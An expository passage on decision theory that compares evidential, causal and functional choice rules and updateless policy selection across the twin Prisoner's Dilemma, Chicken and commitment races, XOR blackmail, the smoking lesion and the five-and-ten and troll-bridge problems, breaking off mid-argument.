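Drescher's predictor and the creator who wants flowers both respond to the agent's policy, but neither is trying to choose its own policy early. When both parties choose early, each has to form beliefs about a choice that may depend on its own. Two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, show how far the choice rule helps in this situation.

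### How similar must the other player be?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* presents the usual argument for defecting, which is that a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

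A causal early stage accepts this argument whenever it holds the other player's choice fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1 + 4r, so defecting is better by 1 + r, even if the other player is an exact copy. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. As in the bet on the digit, a causal agent would cooperate if someone made the copy after the early stage had chosen.

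The causal argument needs only the order of the payoffs, but an evidential early stage also needs their sizes. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, and suppose that p is the same whichever choice the agent makes:

Cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Defect: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

The agent cooperates if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If p is 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If p is 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

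The threshold depends on the stakes. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the version from the FDT paper, in which mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. With these payoffs, p only has to exceed 50.05%, so an evidential agent would cooperate even if the other player resembled it only very slightly.

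However, a high rate of matching choices is not enough to make the evidential agent cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates 90% of the time, independently of the other. Their choices match 82% of the time, well above 5/7, but the agent's choice is no evidence about the other player's. To allow for such cases, let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. The evidential agent cooperates when 3a exceeds 1 + 4b. If the players are independent, a equals b and the agent always defects. The 5/7 rule is the special case in which a = p and b = 1 − p.

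An early stage that uses functional decision theory evaluates cooperating by supposing that its function returns "cooperate" everywhere that function is computed. Against an exact copy, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. But there is no agreement about what it should do when the other player's program is slightly different.

### When the resemblance is only approximate

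*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that a functional agent should expect to defect against almost anyone it meets. Real agents can't compute the ideal version of their decision theory. They estimate expected utilities from samples, use rules of thumb for difficult plans, and have different amounts of computing power. Two agents that try to follow the ideal theory will therefore run different approximations of it.

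In a graph of logical dependence, both approximations are downstream of the ideal theory, and neither is downstream of the other. An agent that sets the output of its own approximation therefore leaves the other's unchanged, so it defects, like the causal agent above. An evidential agent instead conditions on its output and learns something about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what the other approximation is likely to do. It can cooperate on that basis if the two approximations are similar enough.

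One might reply that the two agents could happen to run the same approximation. Suppose this has probability s, and that otherwise the other player cooperates with probability r whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then better for a functional agent if 2s exceeds (1 − s)(1 + r). So s must be above one third if a player with a different program would always defect, and above one half if it would always cooperate. According to the post, the real probability is far too small, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the two agents' approximations must match exactly.

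The author considers two better replies. The first is that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly on simple problems, including this one, and approximate it only on hard ones. But given how the post draws the graph, they would then have to separate simple problems from hard ones at exactly the same point. The second is that an agent that knows both approximations come from the ideal theory might reason as though it were choosing the ideal theory's output, which would give it partial control over the other player. The author finds this plausible at first sight but doesn't know how to formalise it, and worries that the agents would only be pretending to have an effect on each other.

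The evidential agent's advantage is smaller if the programs were never approximations of a common ideal. Two developers might start their systems from different basic principles and let each improve with experience. The resulting systems could be too weakly correlated for either choice rule to recommend cooperation.

Players with identical programs can fail to cooperate when their roles differ. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact clone, who are randomly assigned the roles of guard and inmate. Mutual cooperation gives the inmate 3 and the guard 4, while mutual defection gives them −1 and 0. An inmate who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the guard with −4, and a guard who defects alone gets 6 and leaves the inmate with −5. Under the published FDT formula, the guard sets the value of F(guard), which does not change F(inmate).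 The guard therefore defects, and so does the inmate.

An agent that ranks whole policies avoids this. Before it knows its role, and assuming its clone has the same policy, "cooperate in either role" is worth (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, "defect in either role" is worth −0.5, and cooperating in only one role is worth 0.5. The post's author accepted that the policy-ranking version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, solves the problem. But it does so only when both players run the same program on different information. Two different programs still need some link between their policies.

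### Where the correlations come from

An evidential early stage has to find values for a and b in its prices. In Demski's scheme, the prices for policies it doesn't favour come from exploration rounds. An exact copy facing the same problem makes the same pseudorandom draw, so the two explore together and their choices match. A near-copy may make a different draw. The agent then tries cooperating or defecting while the other player carries on as usual, and it sees that defecting gives a higher payoff. So although Demski's formula is evidential, an agent that learned only from such rounds might still defect against a near-copy. To cooperate, it would need to learn about the correlation in some other way, or to face a player that can foresee the draw and respond to it.

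It can learn in other ways because a logical inductor's traders apply patterns they have found to new questions. A trader that is good at predicting how similar programs behave can also bet on what this program would do if the agent cooperated. But the agent takes only one of its options, so nothing ever tests the bets conditional on the others.

That makes disagreements hard to resolve. Martín Soto imagines two evidential agents deciding together whether to make a small sacrifice, in the hope that doing so is evidence that a third agent will do something they want. One thinks the third agent is 90% likely to do it if they make the sacrifice and 30% likely if they don't. The other thinks the correlation is very weak. Whatever they decide, they will never find out what the third agent would have done if they had decided differently. If these probabilities were values of a and b in the Prisoner's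 Dilemma, the first agent would cooperate, because its expected payoff would be 2.7 from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting. An agent that put them at 60% and 50% would defect, because it would expect 1.8 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

Soto suggests that the two agents compare the methods behind their estimates. Each method also predicts the answers to mathematical questions that do get answered, so the agents can see which method has the better record and trust it more about the third agent. With logical inductors, they could combine the most successful traders from both. But a trader may have done well only because its rivals were bad, so it would be more thorough to run a single inductor containing all the traders from both sides and everything either side has observed, though this would take much more computation.

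This assumes that methods that work on ordinary mathematics also work on suppositions that never come true. Soto thinks nothing better is available. The cut-off is still a problem, though, because by the time the combined inductor has learned a good method, it may also have worked out what the third agent does.

Disagreements may also last indefinitely without either side making a detectable mistake. In another of Soto's examples, Alice considers a commitment that would make cooperation easier, but rejects it because she predicts that Bob would react badly. Bob would have reciprocated, but since Alice never makes the commitment, she never tests her prediction and can make the same mistake next time. Two logical inductors could get stuck like this even as their beliefs about actual mathematics became arbitrarily accurate. Forced exploration could get them out, but it could also disrupt cooperation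 that was working. Soto is mildly optimistic that very capable agents would develop methods similar enough to let them cooperate, if cooperation were all they wanted.

Different cut-offs are a more immediate source of disagreement. Suppose two agents are identical except that one has an early stage of 19 days and the other 1,000 days. The slower agent has time to reproduce the faster agent's choice. If it finds that the faster agent will cooperate unconditionally, then a and b both equal 1, and defecting yields 5 instead of 3. An evidential agent will then defect against a program almost identical to its own, because it has learned what that program does. The faster agent needs a policy that makes its cooperation depend on the other player's.

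### NicerBot

Demski suggests that agents using policy selection might settle on such a policy, which he calls NicerBot. The late stage estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, and the agent cooperates with a slightly higher probability.

Without the small addition, two players who matched each other's probability of cooperating could stay at any level, including 20% or zero. With an addition of one percentage point, two players starting at 20% would move to 21%, then 22%, and so on until both always cooperated. This assumes that each can accurately estimate the other's probability but cannot predict the particular random choice. Demski would get the randomness from mathematical sentences constructed so that the market cannot predict them.

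Against NicerBot, a player does better by cooperating more, because each increase in its probability of cooperating raises NicerBot's by the same amount. But it does best by cooperating slightly less than always. If the player cooperates 99% of the time, NicerBot always cooperates, and the player's average payoff is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.02, compared with 3 if it always cooperates. Two NicerBots are therefore not in equilibrium, because either could gain by changing its policy alone. Demski finds it plausible that play would stay close to NicerBot anyway, but he doesn't prove it.

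The choice rule still affects whether NicerBot's offer works. A player has a reason to cooperate only if it thinks NicerBot's estimate depends on its own policy. A player that uses a causal rule and regards the estimate as already fixed will defect. NicerBot correctly expects this and cooperates only 1% of the time. An evidential or functional player can respond to the offer if it sees a link between its policy and the estimate, as with Drescher's predictor.

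Policies could also respond to much other information in the late prices, such as features of the other player's program or facts unrelated to the game. Demski doesn't know what would happen if they did, and expects the result to change dramatically if the players had different cut-offs.

### Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player wants the other to cooperate, and the danger is that both defect. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or hold course. Suppose that if both yield, each gets 1. If only one yields, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. If neither yields, they crash and each gets −10.

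Against an opponent who yields with probability r, whatever the agent does, the options are worth:

Yield: r

Hold: 2r − 10(1 − r) = 12r − 10

Holding is better if r is above 10/11, or about 91%. Against an exact copy, an evidential early stage yields, because yielding gives 1 and holding gives −10. It would also yield to a near-copy that made the same choice only a fifth of the time, because yielding is better if the probability of a match is above 2/13, or about 15%. A functional early stage yields to an exact copy for a similar reason.

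A causal early stage holds the copy's choice fixed, so it has to guess r. If it thinks the copy is 95% likely to yield, holding is worth 1.4 and yielding 0.95. It holds, and the copy makes the same calculation, so they crash. With a guess below 10/11, both would have yielded. The table shows what the three rules recommend in the two games:

| Choice rule | Prisoner's Dilemma, exact copy | Prisoner's Dilemma, near-copy that matches 90% of the time | Chicken, exact copy |
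|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | cooperate | cooperate | yield |
| Causal, with the other's choice held fixed | defect | defect | hold if r is above 10/11 |
| Functional | cooperate | no agreed verdict | yield |

Copies are a favourable case in Chicken because, unlike an agent and an ordinary rival, they can't take different sides. If the rival reads the agent's policy and then does what is best for itself, it yields to an agent that is certain to hold and holds against an agent that is certain to yield. The agent then gets 2 for holding and 0 for yielding under all three rules, provided that the functional agent's graph includes the effect on the rival. So under each rule the early stage should commit to holding, though the rival's early stage may have reached the same conclusion.

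### The race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes how this can end in disaster. Kokotajlo discusses agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their options, regardless of how those options arose. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in to threats when resisting would be worse. If two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw away its steering wheel wins.

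Which agent moves first depends on what each knows when it chooses, and need not match their order in time. An agent that has worked out that its rival will hold can only choose between 0 and −10. It would have done better to commit before working that out, so that the rival had to take the commitment into account. Even thinking in general terms about the rival's likely choice could reveal too much. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early.

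If the agent with a 19-day early stage commits to holding and the agent with a 1,000-day early stage works this out, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. The second agent would therefore have been better off with a shorter early stage. If it had stopped after 4 days, it might have won, but its prices would have been worse, and its rival has the same reason to stop sooner. If both commit before they can take account of each other, both hold and get −10.

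An agent could still have this problem even if it avoided committing itself to aggression. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying for the other side to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give it. That solution is a standard formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. The other system uses a different formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each counts the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo adds that he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he could not make the resolution binding.

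*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent should refuse to simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment. This prevents the rival's commitments from influencing the agent, but the rival can do the same. The author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal could stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

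### What early choosers can't see

Demski came to doubt that a better version of policy selection would solve this. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he argues that UDT lacks tools for coordinating several agents, and that this lack is connected to its trouble with logical uncertainty.

An updateless agent does well against opponents who find out its policy and respond to it. It can bully them, or make clear that bullying it won't work. When two updateless agents meet, both have to choose at the same time, and each wants to choose without looking at the other's choice. Agents using other theories also face simultaneous choices, but they can draw on what they have learned about how such games go. Two updateless agents enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". There are many more policies than acts, so each also has a harder problem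 than someone choosing a single act, and less time to solve it.

Chicken has two equilibria in which one player holds and the other yields, and the rules of the game don't determine which player gets which role. In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination, and learn from the results, which is already a kind of updating. Demski points out that even agents that reason by formal proof can seem to learn this way. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that the other player cooperates. Demski interprets its proof as a record of imagined rounds, which makes FairBot resemble a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again.

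Repeating a game makes cooperation possible, but according to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can also sustain many other outcomes, including very bad ones. So the players still have to settle on one outcome.

An agent can coordinate with its own possible future selves because they all go back to the same early beliefs, but two separate agents may go back to different ones. People often agree in practice because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, and early beliefs leave out that learning. Demski compares this to moral theories that ask people to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. These theories need everyone to be behind the same veil.

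The comments on Demski's post include an example in which greater computing power is a handicap. A proof-based version of UDT yields in Chicken unless it can prove that its opponent will yield. One commenter said that a person with much less computing power should hold against it. The agent can simulate the person, find that the person holds, and then see no better option than yielding. To avoid this, it would have to refuse to treat the result of its simulation as a fixed fact, which is a logically updateless choice that it can't make.

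Another commenter concluded that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because the right strategy depends on which other players exist. Demski accepted this for games with several equilibria, but thought it was a bad way to understand the problem. The equilibrium concept assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, and that knowledge is what needs explaining.

Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about observations. He no longer thinks updatelessness makes sense for logical facts, though he is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. He suggests that agents might learn to be updateless instead of starting that way. If each agent built its veil of ignorance carefully from what it had learned, their veils might be more alike.

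### Does updateless choice require ignorance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky also thinks that information should not harm a properly updateless agent. In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he allows one exception, where a perverse agent makes itself worse off by punishing the updateless agent for having learned something.

Soto again replies that the agent has to decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. In Chicken, an agent that has committed to holding can safely learn that its rival will hold too, in the sense that the news won't change what it does, but it will still crash. If its action had depended on the news, a rival could have exploited it. Agents with different early beliefs will make different decisions about which information to act on.

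Yudkowsky has also explained how he thinks a sensible agent would deal with an opponent who claims to be committed. Suppose two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one insists on $6. A player who considers $5 fair should agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player demanding $6 then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the demand gains them nothing. The same idea works in Chicken. If the agent yields to a committed aggressor with a probability just below 11/12, the aggressor gets on average slightly less than the 1 it would have got if both had yielded.

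With this policy, the agent loses about 0.83 each time it meets an aggressor, compared with 0 for always yielding. The policy is worth having if potential aggressors take it into account before they commit. It doesn't deter those who have already committed, and it can be wasteful when two honest players disagree about what is fair. If one thinks the other is entitled to only $4 of the $10, and the other insists on $6, the first should agree less than two thirds of the time, so more than a third of their negotiations would fail.

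Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he can't derive one from first principles. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to turn the reasoning into a decision theory even informally. Soto doubts that greater intelligence would be enough. Some tasks don't get easier as an agent becomes more capable, such as beating a copy of itself at Go. More capable bargainers would find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share for themselves.

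Changing the choice rule can't solve this part of the problem. Suppose two different agents each have early beliefs that give the other a probability r = 0.95 of yielding, and neither sees any correlation, causal effect or shared function connecting their choices. The evidential, causal and functional formulas then all give 12r − 10 = 1.4 for holding and r = 0.95 for yielding, so both agents hold and each gets −10. Better early beliefs could prevent the crash, but an agent that takes longer to form them gives its rival more time to commit first.

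## A blackmail letter and a smoking gene: does conditioning mistake evidence for control?

An evidential agent cooperates with a near-copy because it treats any correlation with its own choice as a reason for choosing. Critics say this leads it to act on correlations that don't help it. The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it picks an option because choosing it would be good news, even if the option does nothing to cause the good outcome.

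Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) put the disagreement into formulas in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Let K be anything that affects the outcome but that the agent's act A doesn't cause, such as whether a house already has termites. EDT weights each possible K by P(K | A), while CDT weights it by P(K). An evidential early stage weights K by P(K | π), where π is a policy, so the critics' objection applies only if the policy is evidence about something it doesn't control.

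### XOR blackmail

In a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 if it received a certain letter. She sends the letter only if the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both (logicians call this "XOR"). The letter explains all this. Suppose that she is never wrong, and that the chance of termites is 1% before any letter arrives.

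An EDT agent that has read the letter conditions on each act. If it pays, the house must be free of termites, and if it refuses, the house must have them:

Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: −$1,000,000

So it pays, although paying does nothing about termites. An evidential early stage compares the two policies before any letter arrives:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000

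It refuses, because the chance of termites is 1% under both policies. The policy affects only in which cases the letter comes. Someone who would pay gets it in the 99% of cases without termites, and someone who would refuse gets it in the 1% of cases with them. Policy and termites are unrelated until the agent conditions on the letter, which depends on both.

Under the causal and functional rules, the agent refuses to pay at either stage. For a causal agent that has read the letter, paying costs $1,000 whatever the chance of termites. If the early stage uses the causal rule and holds the forecast fixed, the policy of paying has an expected cost of 10 + 980r dollars, where r is the probability that the predictor has forecast payment. If the early stage uses the functional rule, the difference is $990, the same as under the evidential rule.

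Even a fallible predictor can exploit an EDT agent that has read the letter. If the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, the agent pays whenever that accuracy is above about 51.3%. At the early stage, paying is the worse policy at every level of accuracy.

Soares and Fallenstein described an earlier version with larger sums. A trading agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter demands $100 million. An EDT agent that has read the letter pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. But on average, the policy of paying costs $100.2 million and the policy of refusing $0.6 million.

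In Demski's account of the problem under policy selection, the late stage has the letter on its list of statements taken as proved. The predictor forecasts the agent's response by simulating an agent with the letter on its list, whether or not she will send it. She then checks for the disaster and sends the letter if exactly one condition holds. The chance of disaster doesn't depend on the policy, so the early stage eventually settles on ignoring the letter. But it has to choose before the letter is on its own list, or it will condition on the letter and pay.

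An early evidential agent would give in to some demands. Suppose the predictor wrote to everyone and put termites in the houses of those she expected to refuse. Paying would then be worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so early evidential and functional agents would pay. An early causal agent would pay only if it chose its policy before she made her forecast.

### Bad news without a predictor

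Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they consider another case stronger because it needs no exotic predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. John sees a light flash green or red in each of two rounds. The light is green 90% of the time if the coin landed heads and red 90% of the time if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it flashes red in any later round. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red.

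If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may have already rigged the light he sees, so it is weaker evidence, and he puts the chance between 50% and 90%. EDT tells him to pay if he fears torture enough, although he can't affect the coin.

This objection also fails against an early stage. Before the first light, the chance of torture is 50% under either policy, and the policy of paying costs $1.09 on average. Half the time John sees red first and pays twice, and 9% of the time he sees green and then red and pays once. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that some theories of what to believe after memory loss would give John no reason to pay. An early stage doesn't need such a theory, because it compares the policies before John has anything to forget.

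They also describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which an EDT agent pays $1 so that the experimenters won't tell it what is in box B. The agent expects that it would take both boxes if it knew, and that the predictor would have foreseen this. An early stage can choose to keep the dollar and take one box whatever the experimenters tell it.

Other correlations arise between the policy and the act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it will then need a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent nearly always takes the $1, it sees taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it. That would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1.

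Conditioning on the policy "take the $100" avoids this mistake if the ray strikes after the agent has chosen its policy. The policy must still have nonzero probability, and the mistake returns if a ray can change the stage at which the agent chooses its policy.

### The smoking gene

In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the correlation can exist before the agent chooses a policy. A common version uses a gene that gives people a taste for smoking and also causes cancer. In this imaginary world, smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to the agent and cancer −100, and that the chance of cancer is 0.8 for people who smoke and 0.2 for people who abstain. EDT compares:

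Smoke: 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

Abstain: −0.2 × 100 = −20

It therefore abstains. A causal agent holds the chance of cancer fixed at some c and compares 10 − 100c for smoking with −100c for abstaining, so it smokes. A functional agent also smokes, because the gene doesn't compute or model anyone's decision.

Choosing early may not help the evidential agent, since it has no letter or red light to disregard. If the gene affects which policy an agent chooses, conditioning on the policies gives the same −70 and −20. (If the gene only makes people's hands reach for a cigarette after they have chosen a policy, it is like the cosmic ray, and conditioning on the policy removes the correlation.)

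Yudkowsky and Soares use two binding commitments to show how the gene differs from Newcomb's predictor. A CDT agent would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction, but it would refuse a commitment not to smoke, even one that took effect before the cancer spread, because giving up smoking would not protect it.

In Demski's scheme, exploration may weaken the correlation, because the gene doesn't influence random choices. If half of all agents get cancer, then in exploration rounds smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining −50. An early stage that learned mainly from exploration would therefore smoke, while one that relied on statistics about other people would abstain.

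But those statistics may not apply to the agent. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, if everyone used EDT and accepted the statistics, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the gene. For the statistics to be accurate, the agent must live among people who decide in some other way, and it must not know this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

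### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent usually knows something about its own inclinations. If the gene works by causing a craving, or "tickle", the agent can notice the craving before it decides whether to smoke. It then already has evidence that it carries the gene, and lighting the cigarette adds no further evidence.

The figures above could arise if 90% of people with the gene and 10% of people without it get cancer, and if seven eighths of smokers and one eighth of abstainers have the gene. Suppose everyone with the gene feels a craving and nobody else does. With a craving, smoking is worth 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining is worth −90. Without one, smoking is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and abstaining is worth −10. So an EDT agent smokes whether or not it feels the craving.

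Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this is really causal reasoning. The craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so conditioning on the craving has the same effect as conditioning on the gene. On this view, a sophisticated evidential agent imitates CDT by holding fixed whatever distorts the correlation between its act and the outcome. Vassend adds that if proponents of EDT and CDT may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ. An evidential agent can reply that it conditions on the craving because it has observed the craving, and that it would do so even without a theory of causes.

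The defence fails if the agent can't detect how the gene affects it. A discussion under the forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* notes that people disagree about what the problem assumes. In some versions the agent can check whether it enjoys smoking, and in others it can't. If the gene interferes with the agent's reasoning, the agent may be unable to carry out some of the options, and it is unclear what a decision theory could then advise.

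The defence also doesn't help an agent that has already received the blackmail letter. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. A related proposal, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's ratification, tells an agent to choose an option only if it still looks best once the agent knows that it has chosen it. Paying passes this test, because the EDT agent would pay even if it knew that it was going to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein think that ratification would probably change EDT's verdict about John and the red light, but they doubt that it is a good requirement, because in some problems it rules out every option.

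Self-knowledge also hurts an agent in Newcomb's problem. An agent that knows it is about to take both boxes can already infer the prediction. If it might still take one box through a random slip that the predictor could not foresee, the slip would not be evidence that the box is full. The agent therefore takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the tickle defence and ratification can produce versions of EDT that smoke but also take both boxes.

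### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski's Smoking Lesion Steelman is a stronger case, in which the correlation is real and the agents can't observe its source. The agents are robots. Half are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10, and the other half value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke.

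Each robot uses its utility function to calculate what to do, but the part of the robot that holds beliefs can't access that function or observe the calculation, so it never notices a tickle. The robot can learn which kind it is only from its own actions.

Suppose the robots use EDT, and that each smokes 1% of the time through exploration. If smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would be strong evidence that the hunter was coming, so they would stop. If they smoked only through exploration, smoking would be no evidence at all, and they would start again. They end up smoking about 1.5% of the time, while the others smoke 1% of the time. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, and a smoke-lover finds its options equally good:

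Smoke: 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50

Abstain: −0.5 × 100 = −50

Smoke-lovers therefore nearly always abstain, and the hunter destroys them anyway. A smoke-lover that uses CDT smokes and gains 10. One that uses FDT also smokes, but it values smoking only 5 more than abstaining because it assigns a 50% chance to the other kind of robot's function controlling its body.

Demski thinks choosing a policy early doesn't help here. The robot already doesn't know its own utility function, so there is no useful earlier state of ignorance to go back to.

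A commenter suggested letting the policy depend on the agent's utility function, as in "smoke if you are a smoke-lover". If both kinds of agent chose this policy, a smoke-lover would value it at 0.5 × (10 − 100) = −45, compared with −50 for always abstaining. But a non-smoke-lover would value it at 0.5 × (−1 − 100) = −50.5, and so would prefer always abstaining. Choosing the policy would then be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and the original difficulty would return. Demski gave essentially this reply, without the figures.

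#### When the causal rule loses

Another commenter changed the payoffs so that the same ignorance harms CDT. The robots no longer mind being destroyed. Smoking still gives smoke-lovers 10, but it later makes them ill, and they lose 100 unless the hunter has destroyed them by then. He always has, so a smoke-lover that smokes actually gets 10.

An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers want to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will almost certainly arrive before the illness. It therefore smokes. A CDT smoke-lover keeps its probability of being a smoke-lover at 50%, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains.

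A third commenter defended CDT's caution with a story that has the same payoffs. A magic sword helps good people do heroic things but torments evil people for life, and nobody knows which kind they are. Someone who believes that half of society is evil should probably leave the sword alone. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroism and infer that they were good, but the problem doesn't allow such introspection.

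Demski later proposed combining the two theories. The agent conditions on having chosen an act, then checks whether that act is still causally best. Under this rule, smoke-lovers smoke in the original robot problem, but can either smoke or abstain in the changed version. A robot that expects to smoke infers that the hunter will come in time, so it smokes. A robot that expects to abstain remains unsure, so it abstains. Demski recognised the rule as Jeffrey's ratification and found no good way to choose between the two outcomes.

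### Knowing the code but not the choice

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed. If their beliefs have access to their utility function, a smoke-lover learns that it is doomed either way and smokes. One could also say that any decision procedure will sometimes choose badly if it lacks an important fact about its situation. But Demski worries that an agent may be ignorant of itself in other ways that are harder to fix.

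Self-knowledge need not make a logically uncertain agent take both boxes. At an early stage, the agent can know its own code, including its utility function, before it has worked out which policy that code will choose. If the gene affects the choice only through the code, and the agent can recognise that effect in the code, then the choice gives it no further evidence about cancer. But if a predictor has run the same code, her forecast still matches the agent's policy, and the agent doesn't yet know either. The same evidential calculation could then recommend both smoking and taking one box.

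This depends on what the early prices reflect. Suppose the agent can read its code but doesn't understand what the gene did to it, and knows only that carriers' programs tend to choose smoking. Learning that its own program chooses smoking would still be bad news. A commenter on the robot problem claimed that EDT and CDT agree for any updateless agent that knows its internal state just before it decides. Demski thought this plausible but not obvious, since nobody has a good account of causal graphs for logical facts.

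The table compares an EDT agent that chooses an act late with one that ranks policies early. In each case, the causal and functional rules make the choice that EDT's critics recommend.

| Case | Critics recommend | EDT choosing an act late | EDT ranking policies early |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pays | refuses |
| John and the red light | refuse | pays | refuses |
| Cosmic ray | take $100 | takes $1, if it expects to | takes $100, if the ray strikes later and the policy has some probability |
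| Smoking gene, inclinations known | smoke | smokes | smokes |
| Smoking gene, influence on the policy hidden | smoke | abstains | abstains |
| Smoke-loving robots | smoke | nearly always abstain | nearly always abstain |

The remaining objections all concern causes of the policy that the agent can't see. They also make the cut-off harder to set. For the agent to avoid paying the blackmailer, the early stage has to stop before the agent learns about the letter. For the agent to smoke, the stage may have to run long enough for it to understand its own code. If the letter arrives before then, no single cut-off gives the evidential rule both results.

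## Policies never tried: the five-and-ten problem and the troll bridge

An evidential early stage can compare only policies it assigns some probability to adopting. It also needs reasonable estimates for policies it rarely follows. Both requirements cause problems even when no predictor, copy or hidden gene is involved.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its expected winnings given that it takes the $10 are zero divided by zero, so the evidential rule has no value to compare with $5.

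An agent that reasons by proof does get an answer, but it can be any answer. Because a material conditional with a false premise is true, an agent that can prove it won't take the $10 can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it acts on that proof, it takes the $5, and the conditional is true only because it did. Logicians in this field call such proofs spurious. The usual protection is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. As long as its axioms are consistent, the agent can then never prove that it won't take an action.

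A learning agent can have the same problem without being certain of anything. Suppose the market initially prices taking the $10 at −10, so the agent takes the $5. A trader can bet that the $10 is worth more if the agent takes it. But the market cancels a conditional bet when its condition fails, so the trader gets the stake back and the price isn't corrected.

Exploration fixes this. If the agent explores in 2% of rounds and chooses at random between the two options, it takes the $10 in about 1% of rounds. The trader wins each of those bets, and the price rises towards 10. From then on the agent normally takes the $10, and exploring costs it about 5 cents a round. Demski treats the problem as barely worth mentioning for policy selection, because exploration guarantees that the agent eventually forms correct beliefs about each policy.

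Exploration can do far more harm in other problems. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski notes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Exploration is also limited because, as *Predictable Exploration* points out, a random trial shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. This doesn't matter when the choice is between the $5 and the $10, but someone could design a problem in which it is decisive.

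### A troll who punishes experiments

In Troll Bridge, the agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing. If the agent crosses as an exploratory move, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The troll must have more computing time than the early stage so that it can work out which rounds are exploration rounds.

Suppose again that the agent explores in 2% of rounds and crosses in half of those. Its average payoff depends on what it does the rest of the time:

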